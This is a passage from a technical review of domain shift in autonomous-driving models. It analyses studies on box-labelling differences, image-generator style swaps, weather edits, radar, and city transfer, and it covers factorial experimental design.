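Differences in labelling rules are a more likely explanation. Waymo's car class includes trucks, which raise its average. Argoverse labels Ford F-Series pickups as cars, while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks. Annotators may also disagree about whether a box should include the wing mirrors. Wang and colleagues checked that most boxes fit tightly around the laser points, but mirrors reflect laser pulses too, so the check doesn't show whether annotators treated mirrors consistently.

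They also compared the boxes with cars sold in Germany and the USA over the previous four years. The average American car was 0.75 m longer, 0.14 m wider and 0.26 m taller than the average German one. The boxes in the other four datasets are 0.78 m longer, 0.37 m wider and 0.20 m taller than KITTI's. The differences in length and height agree well with the sales figures, but the difference in width is more than twice as large in the boxes.

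The difference in box width between KITTI and the other datasets looks more like a difference in how annotators drew the boxes than in the size of the cars. KITTI's boxes are 17 cm narrower than expected from German sales figures, while the other datasets' boxes are about 5 cm wider than expected from American ones. KITTI dates from 2011, so its cars may be smaller than those in the sales figures, but that would explain the widths only if cars had grown much more in Germany than in America. There is little sign of that in the lengths, since KITTI's boxes are 51 cm shorter than the average car sold in Germany and the other datasets' boxes are 48 cm shorter than the average car sold in the USA.

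Wang and colleagues then repeated statistical normalization with the sales figures in place of the datasets' own averages. The 3D AP of the KITTI-trained detector was:

| Target | No correction | Dataset averages | Sales averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 | 32.8 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
| Lyft | 51.8 | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 22.8 |

On nuScenes and Lyft, the sales figures work about as well as the datasets' averages. On Waymo, which has the widest boxes, they recover 15% of the transfer loss instead of 56%. The missing 41 percentage points come from box dimensions that national sales don't predict, whether because of labelling rules, the trucks in Waymo's car class or an unusual local fleet. (These shares don't translate directly into centimetres, since a small change in width can push many boxes over the 0.7 threshold at once.)

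The difference in labelled box size is therefore the main reason that a detector fails when moved between KITTI and Waymo, but it is unclear how much of that difference comes from the cars themselves and how much from labelling rules. One could check by comparing the boxes that the two teams of annotators drew around the same car model. The distinction matters because a self-driving car braking for a truck needs the truck's real dimensions.

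The result is also limited to cars. The average pedestrian is 1.76 m tall in KITTI and 1.75 m in Waymo, so Wang and colleagues expect resizing to help less with pedestrians.

### One city's layout in another city's style

An image generator can swap appearance while keeping the layout. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on the Singapore data in nuScenes, tests them on the Boston data, and uses a generator to produce images of Singapore's streets in the style of Boston.

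The generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. At each step it receives the lane lines from Singapore's map and the 3D boxes of the road users, projected into each camera's view. It also receives a description of a Boston scene that a vision-language model wrote from unlabelled video. Since the lanes and boxes come from Singapore, the Singapore labels should still fit the new images.

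Qian and colleagues first trained each model on the generated images and then on the real Singapore ones. They used a different model for each task: StreamPETR to detect objects, CVT to map the area around the car and UniAD to plan a path. In a control, they gave the generator descriptions of Singapore instead of Boston. All the scores below are for Boston:

| Training data | Detection (mAP) | Mapping (IoU) | Path error |
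|---|---|---|---|
| Real Singapore | 10.18 | 43.47 | 1.045 |
| Same, plus generated images in Singapore style | 11.24 | 46.12 | 1.169 |
| Same, plus generated images in Boston style | 13.06 | 50.84 | 0.984 |
| All of nuScenes | 16.45 | 76.01 | 0.871 |

Compared with training on real Singapore data alone, training with Boston-style images recovers 46% of the loss in detection, 23% in mapping and 35% in path error. Part of that gain does not come from the Boston style, because Singapore-style images also improve detection and mapping. The change from the second row to the third better isolates the effect of style, and it recovers 29% of the loss in detection and 15% in mapping.

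For path error, the same step recovers 106%. Adding generated images in Singapore style makes the planner worse, and using Boston style instead more than reverses that harm. Appearance therefore explains either a third of the planning loss or all of it, depending on which row is the baseline. The control row is the fairer baseline, but in that row the generator itself harms the planner two thirds as much as the style helps.

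The last row is an imperfect reference because its models trained on more than twice as many real samples. Qian and colleagues also describe the Boston test set as containing all the Boston scenes. If so, a model trained on all of nuScenes has trained on some of its test scenes, which would inflate the loss and shrink every share. The paper gives a single score per setting, so a style effect of 1.8 points of mAP could be partly due to variation between training runs.

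Even a precise result would not isolate a single factor. Qian and colleagues use "style" to cover materials, lighting, vegetation, signs and architecture together, and their Boston descriptions vary in weather, season and time of day. If the Boston footage were sunnier, the model could do better because of the light, and the buildings might not matter. An investigator could separate these effects by pairing Singapore and Boston descriptions that have the same weather and time of day.

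The generator can also add anything the lanes and boxes don't specify, such as kerbs, shopfronts or unlabelled roadside objects. Qian and colleagues state that the layout is preserved but don't measure how often the generated cars match their boxes. The fixed layout also keeps Singapore's traffic on the left, so the models learn from Boston-style streets with left-hand traffic, although Boston drives on the right. The swap can't show how much of the loss comes from this mismatch.

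### Editing the test images

Instead of retraining the model, an investigator can edit the images it receives during the test, which gives change-one effects.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, used an image generator to redraw 2,304 real NAVSIM scenes in ten ways each, including heavy rain, snow, sunset, motion blur and the look of a video game. They tested three planners on the original and edited images, using NAVSIM's extended score. They built a second version of each planner around DINOv3, a general-purpose image model whose weights they kept frozen during training.

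| Planner | Original images | Edited images | DINOv3 version, original | DINOv3 version, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 85.7 | 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 87.2 |

The standard planners lose 5.0 to 8.5 points. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tested LTF with a smaller DINOv3, either freezing the image model or training it along with the planner. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images, but on edited images the frozen version scored 84.5 and the trained one 79.9. Training the image model on driving data therefore seems to make it dependent on the appearance of that data.

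The edited scores average over several appearances, so they don't show whether rain does more harm than sunset. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also claim, without measuring it, that the edits barely change the scene's geometry. The frozen versions give this some support because they lose less than a point on the same edited images, which would be unlikely if the generator had often moved lanes or cars.

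But the standard planners may still be reacting to traces of the generator rather than to the rain. Checking this requires a control re-rendering, in which the generator redraws the scene without changing its content. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) includes such a control, comparing a planner's results on altered scenes with its results on regenerated originals. But the altered scenes change the other vehicles' behaviour, their appearance and the car's own actions together, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those factors.

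Editing the weather in an image can also remove information, as real weather does. The heavy snow instruction in *The Constant Eye* includes snow on the ground, which is realistic but may hide the lane markings. Slowing down would then be sensible, but the NAVSIM score gives less credit for slow progress. GTRS-Dense's progress score falls from 81.8 to 75.9 on the edited images, while its collision score falls only from 99.0 to 97.7, so some of its lost points may reflect caution.

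*AutoWeather4D* (2026), a method for changing the weather in Waymo videos, aims to distinguish such side effects from errors. It compares image features patch by patch before and after the edit, using a measure designed to allow wet reflections and settled snow but penalise invented content. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) uses an automatic validator to check that the edit has preserved the road.

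Edits to single objects allow a more direct test of a planner's decisions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a procedure for this:

1. A detector lists the objects in the front camera's image.
2. A vision-language model proposes at most one edit from a fixed list of permitted types.
3. An image editor carries it out.
4. The planner runs again with the edited image, while its other inputs stay the same.

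Keeping the other inputs fixed isolates the effect of the image, but the inputs can then contradict each other. If the editor removes a car that the driver was braking for, the recorded speeds still show the braking. A planner that continues to slow down may be relying on those speeds, so this doesn't prove that it ignored the car's removal.

The edit may also fail. *TrafficImag* (2026) tested image editors on views from roadside cameras. GPT Image 2 successfully removed a vehicle in 90.0% of cases but inserted one in 76.7%. Insertion is harder because the new vehicle needs the right lane, heading, size, lighting and contact with the ground. If a planner reacts only to successful insertions, a true effect of 20 points would be measured as about 15. Someone therefore has to check the edits before counting the planner's failures.

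An edit that succeeds can still change the rest of the image. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, call this edits leakage. In everyday photographs, they found that recolouring an object can alter its surroundings slightly, but enough to affect a model that classifies every pixel. They confine the edit with a mask and use a second segmentation model to exclude damaged regions from the test. This filter may also exclude regions that are undamaged but difficult, and so hide part of the drop in performance.

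Edits can also show how strongly different changes affect a model's internal representation. *SparseWAM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 400 pairs of original and edited images for each of four edits. Two edits should change the driving decision (removing the car ahead and inserting a pedestrian), and two mainly change the background (night and rain). The paper measured how far each edit moved an image encoder's representation of the scene, relative to its magnitude. With DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, the shift was 0.30 for the object edits and 0.69 for the background edits. With the paper's own compact encoder, trained for planning, the figures were 0.74 and 0.52.

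This suggests that training for planning made the encoder more sensitive to road users than to light and weather. But the comparison is uneven because night and rain alter the whole image, while a pedestrian fills only a small part of it. DINOv2 describes each image with 3,936 patches, and a pedestrian leaves most of them unchanged, while the compact encoder uses 16 summaries of the whole scene. Inserting a harmless object of the same size, such as a bin on the pavement, would show whether the compact encoder responds to the pedestrian or to any new object.

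## Comparing real recordings that differ in one factor

Comparing real recordings avoids the errors that simulators, renderers and image generators add, but it requires two sets of drives that differ in little besides the factor of interest. Nobody controlled the other conditions during these drives, so the investigator has to find out what else changed.

### Choosing the recordings

The simplest way to keep the sensors and labelling rules constant is to stay within one dataset and divide its drives by weather, road type or city. The dataset's tags name only the intended difference. Before testing a model, an investigator should compare the groups on everything else in the files:

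- the calibration data, which give each sensor's position and each camera's focal length
- the average size of the labelled boxes and the number of objects per frame, which should hardly change if only the weather does
- the mix of streets, speeds and times of day
- the number of separate drives, and not just of frames

It also helps to split one group in half by drive and compare the halves. If a detector's score differs by 8 points between two sets of dry drives in the same city, a 10-point difference between dry and rainy drives is weak evidence that rain affects the score.

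### Sensor, location and weather gaps for lidar

Eskandar and colleagues used their six source-target pairs to represent sensor, location and weather gaps, and chose every checkpoint using source data alone. PV-RCNN's 3D AP shows how differently the pairs behave. (The Kirkland row uses Waymo's scoring rules and the others use KITTI's.)

| Source → target | Gap it represents | What else changes | Cars | Pedestrians |
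|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → KITTI thinned to 32 lines | sensor | nothing | 77.6 | 54.0 |
| KITTI → KITTI thinned to 16 lines | sensor | nothing | 54.1 | 27.1 |
| Waymo → KITTI | location | field of view, labelling rules | 16.6 | 50.2 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | location and sensor | labelling rules | 20.4 | 5.8 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | location and sensor | labelling rules | 10.5 | 17.5 |
| Waymo → Kirkland | weather | town | 54.3 | 25.8 |

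Only the two thinned versions of KITTI change a single property, so the labels for the other pairs are approximate. Eskandar and colleagues themselves later treat Waymo to nuScenes as mainly a sensor gap because the average object sizes are close.

Per-class scores can help identify the cause of a failure when the labels don't. When PV-RCNN is trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, it fails on cars but still finds many pedestrians. Pedestrians are about the same height in both datasets, so one would expect this pattern if the difference in car box size causes most of the loss. Reducing the lidar from 32 lines to 16 hurts pedestrian detection more, lowering PV-RCNN's score by about 30% on cars and by half on pedestrians.

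For weather, Eskandar and colleagues used drives that Waymo recorded in the rain in Kirkland, near Seattle, with the same type of lidar as its other drives. In a separate run, PV-RCNN's AP for vehicles fell from 71.2 on ordinary Waymo scenes to 55.5 in Kirkland, and its AP for pedestrians fell from 67.7 to 22.2. Detectors trained on Kirkland's own rainy drives generally did no better there, and did worse on pedestrians. The transfer loss is therefore around zero or negative, and the difficulty term accounts for the whole drop. They conclude that rain is hard for detectors however they are trained.

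That may be right, but the Kirkland detectors were trained on far fewer labelled objects. Kirkland's training set contains 312,000 labelled cars and 21,000 pedestrians. The fifth of Waymo's training data used for the other detectors should contain about 940,000 cars (three times as many) and 440,000 pedestrians (21 times as many). A Kirkland-trained detector is therefore a weak reference, especially for pedestrians. The two sets of recordings also differ in both town and weather. Dry drives from Kirkland, or rainy ones from the source cities, would separate the effect of the town from that of the weather.

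Eskandar and colleagues also compared detector architectures. They conclude that transformers, which can relate distant parts of a scan, are more robust than convolutional networks if the detector also keeps features of individual laser points. Averaged over the six pairs, the transformer detector VOTR-TSD scores 41.3 on cars and its convolutional counterpart PV-RCNN scores 38.9. But the whole advantage comes from the nuScenes-to-KITTI pair, where the scores are 26.3 and 10.5. PV-RCNN is slightly ahead on average over the other five pairs, and also on pedestrians over all six. Repeated training runs on nuScenes-to-KITTI would be needed to tell whether the transformer makes any difference.

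### When a repair identifies a cause

Much of the same study changes the detector or its training to find what restores the lost accuracy. A successful change may compensate for a fault elsewhere or simply produce a better detector, so it doesn't by itself show what caused the loss.

Anchors did not cause SECOND's failure in the move from Waymo to KITTI, even though changing their size at test time restored its performance. CenterPoint, which has no anchors, scores only 13.9 on the same pair. Three versions of SECOND, trained with small, medium and large anchors, also did badly when tested with their training anchors.

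Where the repair works is more informative. Eskandar and colleagues retuned the anchors of seven detectors. Retuning added between 30 and 55 points from Waymo to KITTI, where the car boxes differ greatly in size. Six of the seven detectors gained only 2 or 3 points from Waymo to nuScenes, where the box sizes are similar. A repair that helps more where the suspected mismatch is larger is decent evidence for that mismatch, even if the repaired part was never at fault.

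Randomly resizing the cars in the training scenes gave a similar pattern. SECOND gained 25.5 points on KITTI but lost 4.6 on nuScenes and 8.4 on Waymo, the dataset it was trained on. The gain on KITTI therefore can't come from a generally better detector.

Line deletion passes the same kind of test for lidar resolution. Eskandar and colleagues randomly deleted half or three quarters of the lines from some of the training scans. This raised PV-RCNN's AP for cars on 16-line scans from 54.1 to 71.6. A detector trained on 16-line scans scored 72.7, so line deletion recovered 94% of the transfer loss. In Kirkland, where the lidar doesn't change, adding line deletion changed the vehicle score by about one point.

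Deleting lidar lines from Waymo scans recovers only 21% of the loss for cars in the transfer from Waymo to nuScenes. Deleting three quarters of the lines leaves gaps of about 1.3 degrees if the lines are evenly spaced, which is close to the spacing in nuScenes, so coarser spacing probably isn't the main problem. The remaining possible causes are the wider vertical field of view in nuScenes and the differences in streets and labelling rules.

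The results at 32 lines are harder to interpret. Line deletion raises the pedestrian score from 54.0 to 61.3, but a detector trained on 32-line scans scores only 51.8. Since the score was already higher than that without line deletion, there was no transfer loss to recover, and the gain must be a more general benefit of varied training data. Testing the augmented detector on full 64-line scans would show how general the gain is.

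Eskandar and colleagues also tested a possible reason why sparse scans harm detection. Many lidar detectors divide space into small boxes called voxels, and a lidar with fewer lines leaves more of them empty. Taller voxels should reduce this difference between sparse and full scans. When the researchers trained three detectors with voxel heights between 6.25 and 12.5 cm, the taller voxels improved mAP by 3 to 7 points on 16-line scans, while scores on full scans changed by only 2 or 3 points. This supports the explanation, but taller voxels also describe every object more coarsely, which may transfer better for other reasons. Counting the empty voxels and checking whether the gain follows the count would test the explanation more directly.

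The evidence is weaker that detectors without anchors are especially robust to bad weather. PV-RCNN with an anchor-free output stage beats the usual version by 3.2 points on pedestrians in Kirkland. But after training on Waymo, it also leads by about 2 points on KITTI and 1 on nuScenes, which Eskandar and colleagues list as clear-weather datasets, so it may just be better at detecting pedestrians in general.

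### Weather and road type with the same radar

In *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions*, Zhang, Abdulatif and colleagues (2024) compared recordings within one dataset at a time. They studied 4D radar, which measures an object's speed, its distance, and its horizontal and vertical direction from the sensor. Radar uses much longer waves than lidar, so rain and fog should disturb it less.

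Their first dataset, K-Radar, comes from South Korea and covers seven weather types with a single radar. Its original split put frames from the same recordings into both training and test sets, so Zhang and colleagues made a new one without that overlap. They trained one model on normal weather and another on a mixture of all seven types, with 8,764 frames each, and ran every experiment three times. The table gives the average 3D AP for cars with a detector called RTNH:

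| Test weather | Trained on normal weather | Trained on the mixture | Total drop from normal weather | Gap to the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31.9 | 32.3 | – | 0.3 |
| Overcast | 30.2 | 32.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Rain | 23.4 | 40.6 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| Fog | 53.2 | 67.1 | −21.2 | 13.9 |
| Sleet | 21.0 | 53.9 | 10.9 | 32.9 |
| Light snow | 17.8 | 81.7 | 14.1 | 63.9 |
| Heavy snow | 0.0 | 17.8 | 31.9 | 17.8 |

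The normal-weather model scores 21 points higher in fog than in normal weather. Fog surely doesn't help, so the foggy recordings must contain easier scenes. The test set has only 14 recordings for seven weather types, so each type's score also depends on the one or two drives that represent it. The 63.9-point gap in light snow may have a similar cause. The new split never puts the same recording in both the training and test sets, but the mixed model may still have trained on another drive along the same snowy road.

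Snow may also involve two factors, snow in the air and snow or ice on the sensor. Zhang and colleagues found that the radar received much less power in snow, and suggest that ice or snow was covering the sensor. A heater could fix only the second problem.

The second dataset is Bosch's own, recorded with five radars in eight German cities. Here rain has almost the opposite effect. When trained on 60,000 frames, RTNH scores 47.7 in rain if the frames come from normal weather, 43.2 if they are mixed and 41.8 if they come from rain. The rain-trained model also loses 7.4 points when tested in normal weather. This resembles the Kirkland result, but the training sets here are the same size, so a shortage of rainy frames can't explain the lower scores.

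Training only in normal weather rather than in mixed weather lowers performance in rain by 17.2 points on K-Radar but raises it by 4.5 on the Bosch data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from the processing that turns radar reflections into points. K-Radar keeps a fixed percentage of the strongest reflections, while the Bosch processing detects peaks. The datasets also differ in country, size and number of radars, so this explanation remains a guess. Reprocessing K-Radar's original measurements with peak detection and retraining the models would test it. Until someone does this, an effect of rain measured with one radar is weak evidence about the effect on another.

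For road type, Zhang and colleagues used only the Bosch data, which keeps the radars and the country the same. The 3D AP of RTNH for cars was:

| Trained on | Tested on urban roads | Rural roads | Highways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban roads | 38.64 | 47.75 | 45.76 |
| Rural roads | 37.10 | 53.57 | 48.07 |
| Highways | 30.31 | 48.49 | 48.35 |

A highway-trained model scores 18.0 points lower in town than on highways. The difficulty term accounts for 9.7 of those points and transfer loss for the other 8.3. The model's score hardly changes on rural roads, but a model trained on rural roads scores 5.1 points higher there. On highways, the urban-trained model scores higher than it does in town and only 2.6 points lower than the highway-trained model.

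Road type still combines several factors, including speed, buildings and traffic density. Urban frames contain 8.12 cars on average and highway frames 4.10. Zhang and colleagues gave each model 200,000 labelled objects to make the training sets comparable, but the highway model therefore probably trained on about 49,000 frames and the urban one on about 25,000. Using equal numbers of frames would instead give the urban model about twice as many objects. Training with equal objects and again with equal frames would show whether the choice matters.

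### Boston and Singapore

nuScenes allows a similar comparison for planners because it covers Boston and three districts of Singapore. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained the end-to-end planner SparseDrive on the Boston drives alone and tested it in all four places:

| Test location | Trajectory error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
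|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 0.51 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.10 |

Singapore drives on the left and Boston on the right, which may contribute to the increase in error. But factors common to all of Singapore can't on their own explain the 0.26 m difference between Holland Village and One-North. If left-hand traffic added the same error everywhere in Singapore, it would raise the error in all three districts equally. If it adds more error in one district than in another, the districts must also differ in some other way, such as the number of turns. The smallest increase, 0.45 m, doesn't measure the contribution of the shared factors either, because each district may add or subtract some error of its own.

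One-North's collision rate is more than four times Queenstown's, although their trajectory errors are nearly the same. These rates probably come from very few collisions. nuScenes has about 6,000 validation samples. If Boston makes up the same share of them as of the training set (55.8%), and the evaluation checks each sample at three points in time, a rate of 0.01% in Boston is about one collision. If the Singapore districts split the remaining samples equally, Queenstown would have about three collisions and One-North about twelve.

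The comparison also assumes that the cars in both cities carried the same cameras in the same positions and that annotators followed the same rules. Fang and colleagues don't report checking either assumption. An investigator could test them by comparing the calibration data of every drive and the boxes drawn around the same car models. Labelling matters more for the collision rate, which depends on the boxes of other vehicles, than for the trajectory error, which uses the car's own recorded path. The investigator should also tabulate weather and time of day by district.

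Fang and colleagues then adapted SparseDrive during the test, without labels, by adjusting 7,680 of its 86 million parameters using the confidence of its detections and the car's observed motion. This removed 36% of the extra error in One-North, 21% in Queenstown and 10% in Holland Village. So few parameters can rescale the planner's internal signals but can hardly store a new street layout. Part of the extra error, especially in One-North, may therefore come from a mismatch in the scale of those signals.

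These figures lack a reference trained on Singapore, so they can't separate transfer loss from difficulty. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, come closer by fine-tuning each planner on the target city. Their own method, RoCA, learns a set of typical driving scenes with matching trajectories and predicts the path in a new scene from its similarity to them. They tested SparseDrive and another planner, VAD, in both directions. The trajectory errors, in metres, were:

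| Planner | Transfer | No adaptation | Fine-tuned on target | Adapted with RoCA and target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | Boston → Singapore | 0.904 | 0.544 | 0.492 |
| SparseDrive | Singapore → Boston | 1.014 | 0.671 | 0.511 |
| VAD | Boston → Singapore | 1.245 | 1.193 | 0.946 |
| VAD | Singapore → Boston | 1.157 | 1.105 | 0.890 |

SparseDrive's transfer loss, measured against the fine-tuned planner, is 0.36 m into Singapore and 0.34 m into Boston. Its fine-tuned error is lower in Singapore, so there is no sign that Singapore is the harder city. VAD's loss is only 0.05 m in either direction, probably because it was poorly fine-tuned. Measured against RoCA's adapted version instead, VAD's loss into Singapore is 0.30 m.

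RoCA can also regularise training without any data from the target city. This lowered SparseDrive's error by 0.11 m in Singapore, but by only 0.02 m in an ordinary nuScenes test with both cities in the training data, so for SparseDrive the method mostly corrects errors specific to transfer. VAD's error fell by 0.07 m in Singapore and by 0.15 m in the ordinary test, which looks more like a general improvement.

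The amount of target data needed to recover the loss is another clue to its cause. Ten labelled scenes recovered most of the loss in the German-American comparison, which suggests a simple mismatch. Fine-tuning SparseDrive on a random 5% of the Boston data recovered 72% of its loss there. In Singapore, fine-tuning on 5% of the data recovered only 4% of the loss, and using 15% recovered 23%. Perhaps a small sample can't cover Singapore's three dissimilar districts, although the paper doesn't test this.

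### The limits of open-loop error

The two studies can't be combined directly. Yasarla and colleagues report an error of 0.904 m for SparseDrive across Singapore, which is lower than Fang and colleagues report for any of their three Singapore districts. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the studies must differ in how they train or score the planner. Yasarla and colleagues note that earlier work used inconsistent scoring protocols, and they adopt a standardised one.

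The evaluation protocol can affect the measured error as much as the city does. On unaltered nuScenes images, Fang and colleagues report an error of 1.13 m for SparseDrive in a table that scores only endpoints, while another of their tables gives 0.62 m after adaptation. Adaptation reduces errors on such images by only about 2% on average, so it probably explains little of the difference. The ratio between these two figures is larger than the ratio between the errors in One-North and Boston.

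A low trajectory error also doesn't imply safe driving. Fang and colleagues selected Singapore scenes in which road users interact strongly. The Boston-trained planner's error in these scenes was 0.84 m, lower than in any district as a whole, but its collision rate was 1.15%, more than twice the rate in the worst district. Cars may move slowly in such scenes, which limits position errors, but have more chances to hit something.

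Open-loop tests are particularly bad at measuring the effect of the driving side. In each frame, the car starts in the correct lane, where a human driver put it, and the planner plans only three seconds ahead. An average error of 1.3 m is much less than the width of a lane, so the planner is not usually heading for the wrong side of the road. Mistakes about the driving side should show up mainly at junctions, and sorting the errors by the direction of the turn would be an easy way to look for them.

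### Road layout or local behaviour

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested how a driving policy transfers from Boston to Singapore in closed loop. They used 800 nine-second test scenarios per city from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded traffic. The policy receives the car's speed and goal, the positions of nearby vehicles, and the surrounding lanes and road edges, but no images.

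After training to imitate human drivers in Boston, the policy reached its goal in 42% of the Singapore scenarios. It doesn't use camera images, so it can't be affected by appearance, which CityGen's style swaps suggested matters to planners with cameras. The policy is also given its destination, unlike the agents that Khanzada and Kwon tested in unfamiliar CARLA towns.

Wang and colleagues then adapted the policy with a method called NOMAD:

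1. They built a simulator from Singapore's map, which includes the direction of traffic, and added speed limits and typical traffic density.
2. They generated eight sets of starting positions and goals for each map segment.
3. They let copies of the policy drive all the cars, with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road.
4. They added a penalty for departing from the Boston policy's habits, to keep the driving human-like.

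The success rate rose from 42% to over 90% without any human drives from Singapore in the training. The policy could therefore learn from the map and practice most of what it still needed to reach its goals. This suggests that road layout and traffic direction were a bigger obstacle than the habits of Singapore's drivers.

The result doesn't separate layout from traffic direction, because the map contains both. Practice on any map might also have helped, because a policy that has only imitated good driving may not know how to recover from its own small errors. To check this, one could give the policy the same amount of practice on Boston's map before testing it in Singapore. Wang and colleagues analyse whether the target city's map is needed.

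Behaviour may still affect how the car drives. A realism score, which compares the simulated driving with human driving in Singapore, rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. But this score includes collisions and road departures as well as speed and acceleration, so it can rise because the policy fails less often, even if it still drives as people do in Boston. The success rate, as Wang and colleagues define it, measures only whether the car gets close to its goal in time, so a policy that leaves unusually large gaps by local standards could still succeed. Reporting the parts of the realism score separately would reveal more about local behaviour.

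For a policy like this one, an investigator could isolate driving side by mirroring the test scenes. Flipping the lanes, vehicles and goals from left to right makes traffic in the Singapore scenes drive on the right and leaves every distance and speed unchanged. The resulting change in the unadapted policy's success rate is the restore-one effect of driving side. Mirroring camera images would also reverse the text on signs and the camera layout.

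Behaviour should matter more for trajectory prediction, where the model's whole task is to reproduce human motion. Wang and colleagues cite UniTraj, in which prediction models trained on large datasets performed poorly in new cities, and another study that found significant differences in behaviour between nuPlan's cities. To attribute such a loss to behaviour, an investigator should first give the model the labelled positions of other vehicles in both cities, so that detection errors don't affect the comparison. The map format, the length of the observed history and the forecast horizon must also match, which is easier within one dataset than between two.

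The investigator could then compare junctions with the same number of lanes, similar speed limits and similar traffic. If the model still does worse in the new city at these junctions and mirroring doesn't help, local behaviour becomes a plausible cause.

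## Testing whether factors interact

Changing one factor at a time can miss an important factor. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025), which describes how BMW validated a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams, shows this with invented data. In the example, a team wants to know what affects the distance at which a sensor detects a car partly blocking the lane. The candidates are the car's sideways offset, its orientation, the speed of the team's own vehicle and rain. The team starts with all four at their low settings, raises one at a time and runs each of the five conditions 20 times. Orientation seems to have no effect. The team then runs all 16 combinations of low and high settings, six times each, and finds that orientation has a large effect.

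Werling and colleagues generated the data from a known formula, and that formula explains the difference. At 8 m/s, turning the car by 30 degrees has two effects on detection distance, −4 and +4 units, which cancel out. At 17 m/s, the second effect changes sign, so the distance falls by 8 units. The first experiment turned the car only at low speed.

### Full and fractional designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of the factors' settings. In the BMW example, it also gave confidence intervals about a third narrower than the one-at-a-time design did, with 96 runs instead of 100, because every run helps to estimate every effect. To estimate the effect of turning the car, it compares 48 runs with the car turned to 48 without, while the one-at-a-time design compares 20 to 20.

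The number of conditions grows quickly, even with only two settings per factor:

| Factors | One at a time | All single changes and pairs | Full factorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1 + k | 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 | 2ᵏ |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 9 | 37 | 256 |

A fractional factorial design tests only a chosen part of the full set of conditions, which saves effort but makes some effects indistinguishable. In the earlier example, a detector faces a coarser lidar, rain and larger cars. An investigator who can test only four of the eight conditions might choose the source and the three pairs, where the drops are 0 (source), 24 (lidar and rain), 35 (lidar and cars) and 33 (rain and cars). The estimated effect of the cars is the mean drop with larger cars minus the mean drop without them, or 34 − 12 = 22 points.

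In the full table, larger cars lower the score by 15 points whatever the lidar and weather. The extra 7 points come from the interaction between lidar and rain. In these four conditions, the cars are larger exactly when only one of lidar and rain has changed, so the design can't separate the effect of larger cars from that interaction. Statisticians call such effects aliased. The other four conditions (each factor alone, and all three together) would have shown a drop of 8 points for larger cars.

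Aliasing is less of a problem when there are more factors. With five factors, an investigator can test the 16 conditions in which an even number of them change. Each factor's individual effect is then aliased only with the interaction of the other four, and the interaction of each pair is aliased only with the interaction of the other three. Werling and colleagues rely on the common assumption that such high-order interactions are small.

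Testing the source, the five single changes and the ten pairs also takes 16 conditions, but each interaction is estimated from only four of them. The fractional design estimates each interaction from all 16 of its conditions, which halves the standard error from about 10 percentage points to 5, assuming 100 episodes per condition and a success rate near 60%. But it averages each interaction over the settings of the other factors, so the result may not hold close to the source.

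Small samples make interactions hard to detect even in simple designs. The paper that introduced the CARLA simulator, *CARLA* (2017), crossed two towns with two sets of weather conditions and ran 25 episodes per combination for each task. At a success rate near 50%, the estimated interaction has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so it would have to be about 40 points or larger to distinguish from noise. The routes in the second town were also about half as long, so the effect of town is mixed with the effect of route length.

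### Adding drops or multiplying success rates

The interactions so far are measured by comparing the joint drop in score with the sum of the separate drops. The alternative is to multiply the shares of the score that remain after each separate shift, and compare the product with the share that remains after the joint shift.

Suppose a policy succeeds in every episode at home, in half of episodes in rain and in half at night. If rain and darkness cause failures independently, it should succeed in 25% of episodes on rainy nights. Multiplying the two success rates also gives 25%, so the interaction is zero. Adding the two 50-point drops instead gives a predicted success rate of zero. Since the drop under independence is only 75 points, not 100, the additive test would show an interaction of −25 points.

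The two predictions differ by the source score times the product of the two fractional losses. For a source score of 100, the difference is 25 points when both losses are 50% and a quarter of a point when both are 5%, so the choice between the predictions matters mainly for large drops.

Whether lidar resolution interacts with object type can also depend on whether effects are assumed to add or multiply. In Eskandar and colleagues' thinning test, going from 32 lines to 16 lowered PV-RCNN's score by 23.5 points on cars and 26.9 on pedestrians, so the effects look nearly additive. But those drops were 30% of its score on cars and 50% on pedestrians, which is a substantial interaction if effects multiply.

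An additive scale suits a company that counts failures, because each percentage point represents the same number of failed drives. A multiplicative scale suits questions about mechanism when the causes act independently. An investigator should choose the scale in advance or report both. If a factor helps in one setting and harms in another, the interaction appears on either scale, because no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can remove it.

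### Five factors in VISTA

Mallak and Maalouf can vary five factors in VISTA: scene (two values), season (four), weather (three), time of day (two) and type of road user (two). These combine into 96 possible environments, of which their main table covers 16. They trained most of their models on rural summer days in dry weather with other cars on the road.

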